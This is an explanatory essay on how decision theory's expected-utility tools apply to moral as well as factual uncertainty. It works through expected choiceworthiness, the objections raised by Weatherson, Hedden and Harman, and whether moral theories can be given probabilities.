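# Uncertainty About Facts and Uncertainty About Values: Which Tools of Decision Theory Apply to Both

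## What is the difference between being unsure of the facts and being unsure of what matters?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Its standard advice is to weigh the value of each possible result by its probability. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed this method for uncertainty about facts, such as whether a drug will work. People are also unsure what is valuable, and philosophers disagree about how much of the method applies to that uncertainty.

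Two anglers have each hooked a fish. The first does not know whether her fish feels anything, since its thrashing may be a reflex without any experience. If she learned that the hook hurts the fish, she would stop fishing. The second has read the physiology and is sure that his fish is in pain, how strong the pain is, and how long it lasts, but he does not know whether a fish's pain gives him any reason to stop.

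The woman has descriptive uncertainty, also called empirical or factual uncertainty, because she is unsure of a non-moral fact. The man has moral uncertainty, because he is unsure of basic moral principles or values and would still be unsure if he knew all the non-moral facts. A rough test for moral uncertainty is therefore whether any doubt would remain if the person knew every fact about physics, fish and the consequences of fishing. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who still has doubts when she knows the relevant facts. She has £20, which will buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows this but is unsure whether she must give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

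The problem of how to act when unsure of what matters is older than decision theory. Catholic theologians argued over something close to it from at least the sixteenth century. Modern philosophers came to it late, and in 2020 MacAskill and colleagues counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treated it at length.

Few real doubts are as purely of one kind as Alice's. A government considering a carbon tax may be unsure both how much the tax would slow warming and how to weigh the interests of future people against those of the living. Sometimes a person cannot tell which kind of doubt she has. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, imagine Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt concerns what chickens can experience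 (a fact) or which capacities make something a person in the morally relevant sense. A doubt about facts can also depend on a doubt about values. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, supposes that he has a wise friend who spends her Saturdays volunteering for the worthiest cause. Where she is this Saturday is a matter of fact, yet his best guess depends on what he thinks the worthiest cause is.

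### The standard method for facts

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case that shows what the standard method does and why people need it. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

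Jill should clearly prescribe drug A, even though it has no chance of being the best drug. One of the other two, B or C, is certain to be better, and each is equally likely to be the best. If Jill followed the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be best, she would prescribe B or C and take an even chance of killing John. The rule fails because it considers only how likely each drug is to be best and ignores how much better or worse each would be than the others.

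Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of choice under uncertainty, repairs this. It assigns to each outcome a utility, a number that represents how strongly the agent or a theory favours that outcome. The expected utility of an option X is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes O, with each weighted by its probability if the agent chooses X:

EU(X) = Σ P(O | X) × U(O)

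The theory's advice is to choose an option whose expected utility is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works Jackson's case through with a utility of 100 for a full cure, 90 for a partial cure and −100 for death:

- Drug A: 1 × 90 = 90
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Drug C: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0

Drug A wins easily, although Jill is certain that it is not the best drug for John.

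Maximising expected utility does not always mean playing safe. Suppose Jill finds some evidence in favour of drug B and now thinks it is the cure with probability p. Its expected utility is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which exceeds 90 once p passes 0.95. At 96 per cent, the formula favours drug B despite a 4 per cent risk of killing a man over a skin complaint. Most doctors would recoil at that risk, but the problem is more with the illustrative number 90 than with the formula.

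### Two senses of "ought"

There are two answers to what Jill ought to do now. In the objective sense of "ought", which depends on all the facts, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. In the subjective, or belief-relative, sense, which depends on what she believes, she ought to prescribe drug A. These senses must be different, because Jill is certain that she objectively ought not to prescribe drug A, yet she does not contradict herself by concluding that she ought to prescribe it.

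The belief-relative sense of "ought" is useful for assigning blame and giving guidance. If Jill gambled on drug B and John recovered, his family would still have grounds to be furious with her. And the advice "prescribe the drug that cures him" is correct but useless to a doctor who can't tell which drug that is. A case from Derek Parfit makes the same point using lives saved instead of invented utilities. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and floodwater is rising. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. Robinson's *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* calculates that blocking either shaft saves an expected 5 lives, while leaving both open saves 9. The rescuer ought to leave both open, despite knowing that blocking the right shaft would save one more.

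What Jill ought to do given her beliefs can differ from what she ought to do given her evidence. If she misreads the journals and becomes convinced that drug B is safe, she ought to prescribe it relative to her beliefs, but she still ought to prescribe drug A relative to her evidence. Philosophers dispute which standard is the important one, and some hold that "ought" has only one proper sense. The argument about moral uncertainty depends little on this dispute, provided that some standard for judging choices takes into account the agent's limited information.

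It matters far more which doubts such a standard should respond to. Podgorski contrasts two rules. "Maximise expected pleasure" takes account of an agent's beliefs about what will cause pleasure but ignores her doubts about whether pleasure is worth having. My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the moral theory in which the agent has most credence (degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1), responds to moral doubt as well. Nearly everyone accepts that Jill's ignorance about the drugs bears on what she ought to do, but there is still dispute over whether the second angler's ignorance about the moral standing of fish bears on what he ought to do.

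### Where utilities come from

The number 90 for a partial cure came from nowhere in particular. Expected utility theory would be of little use if its numbers were always inventions of this kind, and there are two ways to do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, a theorist can take utilities and probabilities as basic and work out from them what an agent should prefer, or can take the agent's preferences as basic and derive the numbers from those. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the latter course in 1944. Their raw material is a set of preferences over gambles, where a gamble is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, such as a 95 per cent chance of a cure and a 5 per cent chance of death. They put four conditions, or axioms, on these preferences:

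- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, so long as the rest of the gamble is the same in both.

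*VNM Theorem*, an entry by abramdemski on the forum LessWrong, summarises the theorem as saying that anyone whose preferences satisfy the four axioms behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. They need not calculate anything or have any number in mind.

To find Jill's utilities, we first choose two numbers freely, say 100 for a full cure and −100 for death. We then offer her a choice between a certain partial cure and a gamble on cure or death, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at a 95 per cent chance of cure, a partial cure has a utility of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−100), which is 90. A utility of 90 therefore means that she is willing to accept one chance in twenty of killing John to clear up the rest of his rash. A doctor who would tolerate no more than one chance in ten thousand has a utility of 99.98 for the partial cure, so the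 case for drug A is even stronger for her.

Two of these numbers were chosen arbitrarily, so the others have meaning only relative to those two. The table shows Jill's original utilities, the same utilities with a different zero and unit (divided by 10, then increased by 20), and a set of numbers that keeps only the order of the outcomes.

| | Original | New zero and unit | Same order only |
|---|---|---|---|
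| Full cure | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Partial cure | 90 | 29 | 12 |
| Death | −100 | 10 | 10 |
| Full cure ÷ partial cure | 1.11 | 1.03 | 2.5 |
| Gap from full to partial cure, against gap from partial cure to death | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 | 9 to 1 |
| Expected utility of drug A | 90 | 29 | 12 |
| Expected utility of drug B or C | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Changing the zero and the unit does not change the verdict in favour of drug A, because it preserves the order of the outcomes and the ratios between the gaps in utility. Death now has a positive number, but this means nothing because the position of zero is arbitrary. The ratios between the utilities themselves also change, so it makes no sense to call one outcome "twice as good" as another on this scale, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10. A scale with these properties is called an interval scale. In the definition that MacAskill and colleagues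 use, if a function U represents someone's values on an interval scale, so does kU + c for any number c and any positive k.

The last column keeps the ranking but changes the relative sizes of the gaps. A full cure is still better than a partial one and death is still worst, but the gamble now beats the safe drug by 20 to 12. An ordinal ranking gives only the order from better to worse, so any transformation that preserves the order is allowed. The ranking therefore fits this column as well as the others and can't settle what Jill should do. To average over outcomes, an agent needs at least an interval scale.

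### Choiceworthiness

Jill's utilities represent her preferences. The second angler needs a measure of how strongly each moral view he takes seriously favours putting the rod away, taking all of that view's reasons together. Philosophers call this measure choiceworthiness. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* uses the word as a generalisation of "utility", partly to avoid presuming that only consequences count. Breaking a promise, for example, can make an option less choiceworthy even when nobody is worse off for it. Decision theory can represent this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the description of an outcome may include the act itself, who did it and from what motive.

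Suppose a fish farm can stun its fish before slaughter at a small extra cost, and everyone agrees the fish would otherwise suffer. On a theory that counts the pain of fish, stunning is much more choiceworthy than not stunning. On a theory that gives their pain no weight, not stunning is slightly more choiceworthy, because it saves money. The uncertainty here is about values rather than facts, the reverse of Jackson's case. An obvious approach is to treat the moral theories as Jill treated the possible effects of her drugs, and average each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each. This average is the option's expected choiceworthiness.

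The analogy with utility is imperfect, though. Makins (2025) observes that the agent's own preferences and desires are central to ordinary decision theory but hardly appear in accounts of moral uncertainty, which rely entirely on the values that moral theories provide. Even if the second angler didn't care about fish at all, a theory on which their pain counts would rank his options in the same way.

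A measure of choiceworthiness does not automatically behave like a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. A utilitarian may hold that an outcome with twice the total welfare is twice as choiceworthy, but she need not be indifferent between 100 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 200 or nothing. If her utility function is the square root of welfare, the certain 100 has an expected utility of 10 and the gamble one of about 7, so she can refuse the gamble without breaking any of the axioms.

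MacAskill and Ord allow that some theories may only rank options by choiceworthiness, which leaves no quantities to average. A theory that also ranks gambles in line with the four axioms has an interval scale, constructed the same way as Jill's. But the zero and unit of that scale are as arbitrary as hers were, so a gap of 10 on one theory's scale can't yet be compared with a gap of 10 on another's.

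## Why might one rule serve for both kinds of uncertainty?

Suppose for now that a gap of 10 does mean the same on every theory an agent takes seriously. Jill's method then extends to moral doubt with hardly a change. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the name Analogical View to the idea that theories of rational choice should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. In its best-known form, the advice is to choose an option A with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

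EC(A) = Σ P(T) × CW(A, T)

The sum is over the moral theories T. P(T) is the agent's credence in T, and CW(A, T) is the choiceworthiness of option A under T.

Makins describes a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing by giving much of the money away. On an impartial theory, the money should go where it relieves the most suffering, which she thinks is the charity Malaria Consortium. On a second theory, she has special obligations to her relatives, and giving them financial security would be slightly better. Her credence is 0.4 in the impartial theory and 0.6 in the family theory.

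| | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium | 1,000 | 40 | 400 + 24 = 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 4 + 36 = 40 |

The formula favours the charity, although she thinks the family theory is more likely to be true. The gap between her options is 990 on the impartial theory and 20 on the family theory, so the formula would favour her relatives only if her credence in the family theory were above 98 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the figure of 20, which many people who believe in special obligations would think too low. They would call it a serious betrayal to give a fortune to strangers while a brother struggles to pay his rent.

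### Older rules and a harder case

The formula is a recent answer to a question that Bartolomé de Medina wrote about in 1577, Blaise Pascal in 1657 and Alphonsus Liguori in 1755. The question divided two Catholic parties in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Jansenists, the stricter party, held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Some Jesuits held that one may act if the principle permitting the action is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

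Both rules depend only on how likely an action is to be wrong, not on how wrong it might be. A case from MacAskill and colleagues shows why this matters. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would cure Charlotte if she received it, but it would leave Anne with a disability, at half the welfare of a healthy life. If Susan splits the vial, both will survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. She is sure she should add up welfare, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

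| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Under the Jansenist rule, Susan may do none of these things, because each might be wrong. Under the Jesuit rule, she may give all of the drug to Anne or all of it to Charlotte, since each option is as likely to be right as wrong. But she may not split the drug, because that is slightly wrong on both theories. This is surely backwards, since splitting the drug is the moral counterpart of Jill's drug A.

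Modern interest began with papers on abortion in the 1970s and 1980s and more general articles by James Hudson in 1989 and Edward Gracely in 1996. Steady attention came only after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). The idea of weighing credence against stakes then spread so fast that Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, calls it the only game in town for anyone who wants a formal theory, even though he thinks it fails. (MITE, for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", is his name for the rule.)

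### Seat belts and steaks

A driver wears a seat belt even though she does not expect to crash, because a crash without it would be much worse than the nuisance of wearing it. Makins compares her to someone who thinks that eating meat is probably acceptable but might be severely wrong. If he gives up meat, he loses only a slightly tastier meal and avoids a considerable moral risk.

Under the formula, even a small doubt can be enough to change the choice. Let b be the amount by which eating meat is the better choice if it is permissible, and L the amount by which it is the worse choice if it is wrong. If the agent has a credence of p that it is wrong, eating meat has the higher expected choiceworthiness only if (1 − p)b is greater than pL, or equivalently if p is below b/(b + L). If the possible wrong matters 99 times as much as the lost pleasure, a credence of just over 1 per cent is enough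 to favour the vegetables. Philosophers call this moral hedging, and My Favourite Theory does not allow it. One danger of hedging is that a theory the agent is almost sure is false can decide the matter if the stakes on it are large enough.

The seat belt example supports giving some weight to the stakes, but it does not show that we should do so by multiplying them by their probabilities and adding the results. A driver who always tried to avoid the worst possible result, however improbable, would also wear a belt. Defenders of the Analogical View therefore need a second argument to support the formula.

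### No separate rule for the weather

The argument for a single rule appeals to parity. Makins points out that we can be uncertain about the weather, elections or financial markets, yet nobody proposes a separate decision theory for each. MacAskill and colleagues add that propositions can be divided in countless other ways, such as into those about biology and those about everything else, and that none of these divisions seems to affect how one should choose. Making an exception for moral propositions alone would be arbitrary. So if maximising expected utility is right for uncertainty about facts, maximising expected choiceworthiness should be the default for uncertainty about morality.

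MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to basic moral truths even if these, unlike the weather, could not have been different. Their example is a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been different either, but someone who has not worked it out should pay up to about 10 cents for the bet.

They also argue from the case of Sophie, who cannot tell whether her doubt about chickens concerns facts or values. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of time and money finding out which kind she had before she could decide what to eat, even though the answer need not change how likely it is that chickens are persons. The philosopher Luca Zanetti doubts that Sophie's situation is possible. He argues that a person torn between moral theories must know what those theories are and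 what they prescribe, and so should be able to tell how much of her doubt is moral. But Sophie could understand two accounts of personhood perfectly well and still be unable to say how much of her doubt came from them and how much from ignorance about chickens' inner lives.

Zanetti's other reply is more damaging. Parity presupposes that we handle all factual uncertainty in the same way, and he argues that we do not. Someone who rolls a fair die knows the odds exactly. A planner deciding how high to build a sea wall may have several models of sea-level rise and be unsure which has the right equations. Zanetti calls this model uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has moved towards expressing such doubt in levels of confidence, from very low to very high, instead of precise probabilities. Some decision theorists would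 also have the planner use a different rule, such as relying only on estimates in which she has enough confidence, given the stakes. A person could reasonably be neutral about risk when rolling dice and very cautious when choosing between models.

This is a good reason not to assume that the expectation formula is right for every doubt about facts. It is a much weaker reason to treat moral doubt as a special case, because doubt about a climate model is itself doubt about facts. If Zanetti is right, the important distinction is between doubts with well-founded probabilities and doubts without them, and most moral doubts, like those about the sea wall, lack them. He concludes that we should treat at least some moral uncertainty like model uncertainty, which is still a comparison with a factual case. MacAskill and colleagues can accept most of this, because their claim is conditional. If precise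 probabilities are unavailable, or if a more cautious rule than expected utility is correct for facts, they would make the same change for morality.

### Does moral doubt matter at all?

Treating moral and factual uncertainty alike is only a default, and a relevant difference between them would overturn it. Several philosophers believe they have found one. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on her beliefs about the facts and on the moral truth, whatever she believes about morality. This view is called externalism because the moral standard lies outside the agent's mind.

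Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, contrasts two cooks. Carla, baking a cake for a fundraiser, reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and is nearly sure that eating steak is permissible, and in the story she is right. Weatherson condemns Carla if she uses the bottle but sees nothing wrong in Martha's eating the steak. Carla risks poisoning people, whereas Martha knows exactly what happens to the cow and risks only being mistaken about morality.

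He admits that this view is unintuitive, and a case from MacAskill and colleagues shows why. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value but takes the opposite view seriously. Ordering the foie gras gains her nothing on either view, and it might be wrong. Ordering it anyway seems like a mistake, and if it is, some standard of choice must take account of her moral doubt.

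Weatherson resists such intuitions with an argument about motives. Martha could not be choosing the tofu out of concern for the cow, because she does not value its interests above her dinner, and in the story she has no need to. Her only remaining motive would be to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson regards this motive as a fetish. A good person pulls a child out of a river for the child's sake, not for the sake of doing right. Weatherson finds the same oddity in choices that affect only oneself. Bruce is nearly certain that a good life consists of health, happiness and friendship. If he gave up an evening of video games with his friends for a less enjoyable one at an art gallery, just in case "higher" pleasures count for more, he would be pursuing his welfare as such instead of the things that make it up.

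Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, rejects every step of this argument. He maintains that a person can hedge without being moved by rightness as such, that being moved by it is not bad, and that how good someone's motives are does not settle what she should do. The last point is hard to dispute, since a man who returns a lost wallet only to impress his date has a bad motive but still ought to return it.

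MacAskill and colleagues think Weatherson offers a false choice. A conscientious person cares about the child and also about whether she is acting rightly; otherwise she would be unmoved to discover that something she does is wrong. They also offer a better test than Bruce's evening out. Rebecca thinks it equally likely that a good life is one of pleasure or one of self-realisation. She can choose a life of pleasure with almost no self-realisation, a life of study with almost no pleasure, or a life with nearly all the pleasure of the first and nearly all the self-realisation of the second, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. It would be strange to call her perverse for choosing the third.

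Weatherson makes a large concession by allowing that a person may sensibly avoid an act because it might be cowardly, or might be free-riding on others' efforts. Someone unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty could then hedge between the two without thinking about rightness as such. Weatherson can still say that a slight doubt about what is valuable need not change what a person values. He describes Annie, who receives faint evidence that her brother has done something horrible and reasonably goes on valuing their relationship as much as before. This reasoning may apply to Martha, whose doubt is small, but it applies much less to Susan, who has no settled view about Charlotte to keep.

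### What would another "ought" be for?

Hedden argues for externalism differently. He thinks it is impossible to compare values across theories in the way the formula requires, and he also asks what purpose an "ought" that depended on a person's moral doubts would serve. He tentatively suggests that the arguments for a belief-relative "ought", which appeal to access to the facts, guidance or blame, do not extend to moral doubt. Moral truths may be a priori, in which case everyone could in principle discover them by reflection alone. People in moral doubt often ought to think harder, but ordinary reasons for wanting true beliefs already explain that. Even if moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing, we can recognize the excuse without adding a separate "ought". For example, a brutal childhood may make a violent man less blameworthy, but there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent.

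The point about excuses is sound, but the one about access is much weaker. Anyone patient enough can work out the thousandth digit of π, but that does not make it foolish to pay 10 cents for the bet, because being able to discover something in principle is little help to a person who has to choose now.

MacAskill and colleagues suppose that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, written after long reflection, that gives her considered view of chimpanzee welfare and the reasons for it. They stipulate that she will later forget the whole episode, so the letter can't improve her future choices. Surely she should still buy it. Yet on either of her two theories, buying the letter is worse than giving the drug to the right patient and keeping the $5. Hedden could reply that reflection makes her more likely to act as the true theory requires. But by that theory's standard it would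 be even better to act on it at once, so the theory alone does not explain why a doctor who can't tell which theory is true should pay for the letter.

On their own account, the disputed "ought" has a fairly modest meaning. It refers to what would be rational for a morally conscientious person, given her preferences and credences. Such a person tries her best to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. This sense of "ought" applies ordinary decision theory to someone who cares about morality, without adding a new moral duty.

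### Ignorance and blame

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that an "ought" that depends on a person's moral beliefs would excuse people who deserve no excuse. Suppose a woman gives her sick husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it is poison. She is blameless because she did what she ought to have done given her beliefs. Harman holds that, in general, people are to blame for an action only if they ought not to have done it given their beliefs. Max, who works for a Mafia family, is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. If moral beliefs help to determine what he ought to do, then he ought to kill and is blameless for it. But he is plainly to blame, so Harman concludes that moral beliefs do not help to determine what he ought to do.

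Harman denies that Anne's innocence gives us a reason to excuse Max. We do not blame Anne because she did not know that she was giving her husband poison, and that explanation is enough. But Max knows that he is killing innocent people. Harman explains the appeal of caution in a similar way. A police officer at a shooting range should hold her fire if there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets, but only because she might kill someone. She does not also need to consider the risk of doing wrong.

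Harman thinks that caution can be misguided when the doubt is purely moral. A father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he must keep his promise, but after hearing some conservative speeches he has a 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, the formula favours breaking the promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that she would be right to resent him if he refused.

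Sepielli (2017) replies in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* that the rule can avoid such results if it uses the credences a person ought to have, given the evidence, instead of those he has. A few speeches are poor evidence that women should not drive, so the father's 10 per cent would shrink to almost nothing. MacAskill and colleagues likewise deny that certainty alone excuses anyone. Susan has an excuse because she has considered all the evidence and arguments available to her, and few fanatics have done the same. Harman anticipates this defence. If people can be justified in believing what those around them teach, a version of Max might have thought about morality as much as most of us do, listened to the objections, and still have been justified in his creed. She would still blame him, because she thinks a person who can believe such a thing already cares too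 little about innocent lives.

She may well be right about Max. Weatherson describes a milder pair of cases that support the same conclusion. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, where bad ingredients cause food poisoning. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, because he sincerely thinks this is proper. When they learn of their mistakes, Hannah should feel sorry for her spouse but has no reason to blame herself, whereas Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed. If this asymmetry is real, the analogy between factual and moral ignorance fails for blame, and people cannot escape blame merely by showing that an action had the highest expected choiceworthiness given their own beliefs.

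Moral doubt may still be relevant to rational choice. Harman's argument depends on a link between blame and the belief-relative "ought", and that link is doubtful if the "ought" is one of rationality. A hired killer may choose his weapon, route and alibi perfectly rationally and still be blameworthy. We take a person's beliefs and aims as given when we ask whether his choice was rational, but we judge them too when we blame him. The verdict on Max is therefore compatible with the formula, so long as its defenders offer it as a guide to rational choice and not as a test of whether someone is blameworthy.

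This defence has two limits. Harman takes her opponents to be making a moral claim that applies even to a man who cares nothing for morality, and a rule for conscientious people gives such a man no reason of his own to be careful. MacAskill and colleagues can say only that he acts as a conscientious person would not, and that criticism is unlikely to trouble him. The defence also does not make every recommendation of the formula respectable. If the formula uses the father's actual credences, he may break his promise after reasoning impeccably from a doubt that he should never have taken seriously, and his daughter would still be right to resent him.

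## Can a moral theory have a probability?

Harman's father had a credence of 0.1 that teaching his daughter to drive was a grave wrong, and the lottery winner had a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory. The formula for expected choiceworthiness requires such numbers. Their meaning is fairly clear when they describe the weather. If a forecaster announces a 10 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about ten of them. But utilitarianism, the theory that we should always do whatever produces the most total welfare, is not true on some occasions and false on others.

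### Necessary truths

Most philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary. If pain is bad in itself, it is bad in every possible world, whereas rain in Paris tomorrow is a matter of chance. This causes trouble for the usual way of constructing probabilities, which Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, sets out. We start with a set of possible worlds and treat each proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. Three axioms then govern the probabilities:

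- No proposition has a probability below 0.
- The set of all the worlds has a probability of 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

If a proposition is the set of possible worlds where it is true, then a necessary truth is the set of all worlds and must have a probability of 1. If moral theories are also necessarily true or necessarily false, everyone's credence in utilitarianism should be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

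This argument proves too much, because it would also rule out doubt about mathematics, such as doubt about the thousandth digit of π. Confidence in a necessary truth can also rise and fall. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but within months it turned out to have a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired in September 1994. The theorem was necessarily true all along, but a sensible mathematician would have become more confident of it, then less confident, and then almost certain.

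It is easier to assign probabilities to moral theories than to Fermat's theorem. The theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics, so anyone who knew everything those axioms imply would have had no doubt about it. But nobody has derived utilitarianism, or its denial, from logic alone, and a person can accept either without contradicting herself. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, makes the same point about theories of rational choice. He grants that it is hard to represent doubt about tautologies, which are true by their logical form alone ("it will rain or it won't"), but he sees no reason to think that the correct theory is a tautology.

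One solution is to replace the possible worlds with all the ways things could be without logical contradiction. Utilitarianism will then be true in some of them and false in others. Another solution is to assign probabilities to sentences instead of sets of worlds. Vallinder's example is "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for the planet Venus. Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, but someone who knows the names only from the evening and morning sky can reasonably doubt it.

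This approach makes the picture of the ideal reasoner less tidy. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, usually imagine someone who never makes a mistake in reasoning and lacks only observations. Here, the reasoner is perfect at logic but ignorant of moral truths that, on many views, she could discover by reflection alone. Russell accepts that anyone who doubts a truth of this kind falls short of ideal rationality. Such a partly ideal reasoner is odd, but a fully ideal one would never need advice about moral doubt.

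### Bets that nobody can settle

The axioms allow a credence of 0.4 in a moral theory, but they don't define what such a credence is. One of the first definitions came from Bruno de Finetti, who appealed to bets. In an example from Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021), a person has a credence of 0.25 in rain if she is indifferent between receiving £1 if it rains and receiving 25p for certain. Money complicates the definition, since many of us would take a certain £1 million over a coin toss for £2 million, even if we had no doubt that the coin was fair. A further complication is that a bet on utilitarianism, unlike a bet on rain, will never pay out, so a person could name any odds without risking money.

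Bets also feature in a well-known defence of the axioms. Suppose Dana has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and a credence of 0.6 in its denial. She would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if utilitarianism is true and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost her £1.20 and are certain to pay £1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Nobody could take Dana's money this way, because nobody can settle the bets. But the loss only illustrates a fault in her opinions, which is that she values the two tickets at £1.20 when she can see that together they are worth £1. She has that fault even if the tickets never pay out.

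A newer argument appeals to accuracy instead of bets. Suppose we count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and measure a credence's error by the square of its distance from the truth. Dana's total error is then 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether utilitarianism is true or false. With a credence of 0.5 in each claim, it would be 0.5 either way. So even without knowing whether utilitarianism is true, she can be sure that her credences are less accurate than they could be. The argument works only if there is a right answer, though nobody needs to know it. We must also treat both answers as open. If we allowed only the one that is necessarily correct, the most accurate credence would always be 0 or 1, and the first difficulty would return.

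Vallinder concludes that the standard arguments for the axioms largely carry over to moral claims, if those claims can be true or false. He adds that a range of probabilities may sometimes describe moral opinion better than a single number. The standard arguments concern only how credences should fit together, so Dana can satisfy the axioms with a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in its denial, or the other way round.

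### Riedener's derivation

Another standard argument starts from coherent preferences. Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from a person's preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived only utilities. We can treat these probabilities as the person's credences. Vallinder finds this approach less convincing in the moral case because its axioms imply that values are always comparable across theories. Riedener defends a version of it for theories about which outcomes are good.

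Riedener uses a person's judgements about which prospects are morally better in the light of her uncertainty. He does not use her ordinary preferences, since she may find a moral theory plausible and care little about morality. Her credence in a theory is the weight she gives it in these judgements. But a theory might have a large weight either because she thinks it probable or because it assigns large values. To separate the two, Riedener considers two sets of judgements. For one set, he stipulates the probabilities of the theories by imagining that God picked the true theory using a random device with known odds. For the other, she has only her own credences. If she is consistent, the values are the same in both sets, so any difference between the judgements must come from her credences.

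His example is someone who is thinking of becoming a vegan. She is sure that only welfare matters, but she is unsure whether animal welfare matters as much as human welfare (the equal view) or half as much (the discount view). Her credences emerge in two steps:

- Suppose God's device gave the two views equal odds. She judges that it would be just as bad for a woman named Maria to die if the equal view is true as for Maria to die if the discount view is true. So she thinks human welfare has the same value on both views.
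- Now suppose she has no odds to go on. She judges that it would be just as bad for two people to die if the equal view is true as for one to die if the discount view is true. So she must think the discount view twice as likely, and her credences are 2/3 in the discount view and 1/3 in the equal view.

Suppose that becoming vegan would raise animal welfare by 1 unit and lower human welfare by 0.6. This is a gain of 0.4 on the equal view and a loss of 0.1 on the discount view. The expected value is 1/3 × 0.4 − 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.07. She should therefore judge it better to become vegan, even though the view she finds more likely makes it a loss.

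Riedener proves that if all such judgements obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a few further conditions, exactly one set of credences fits them. One of these conditions is that a prospect is better overall if it is better on some theory and at least as good on all the others.

Nobody will ever face a choice in which Maria dies only if a certain moral theory is true. Riedener admits this but thinks that judgements about such choices make sense, and that artificial cases help to isolate what a person thinks. Hedden doubts that we have such judgements. He reports few if any intuitions about which prospects are better under moral uncertainty, and thinks we wanted a theory because we lack them. Riedener replies that most people can manage easy cases. Even someone unsure whether equality matters in itself would probably prefer an equal distribution to a grossly unequal one with very slightly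 more welfare. This is fair, but the derivation needs much finer judgements, and few people could honestly say that two deaths on one theory exactly balance one death on another. Riedener accepts that moral credences may reasonably be vague but sets the matter aside for simplicity.

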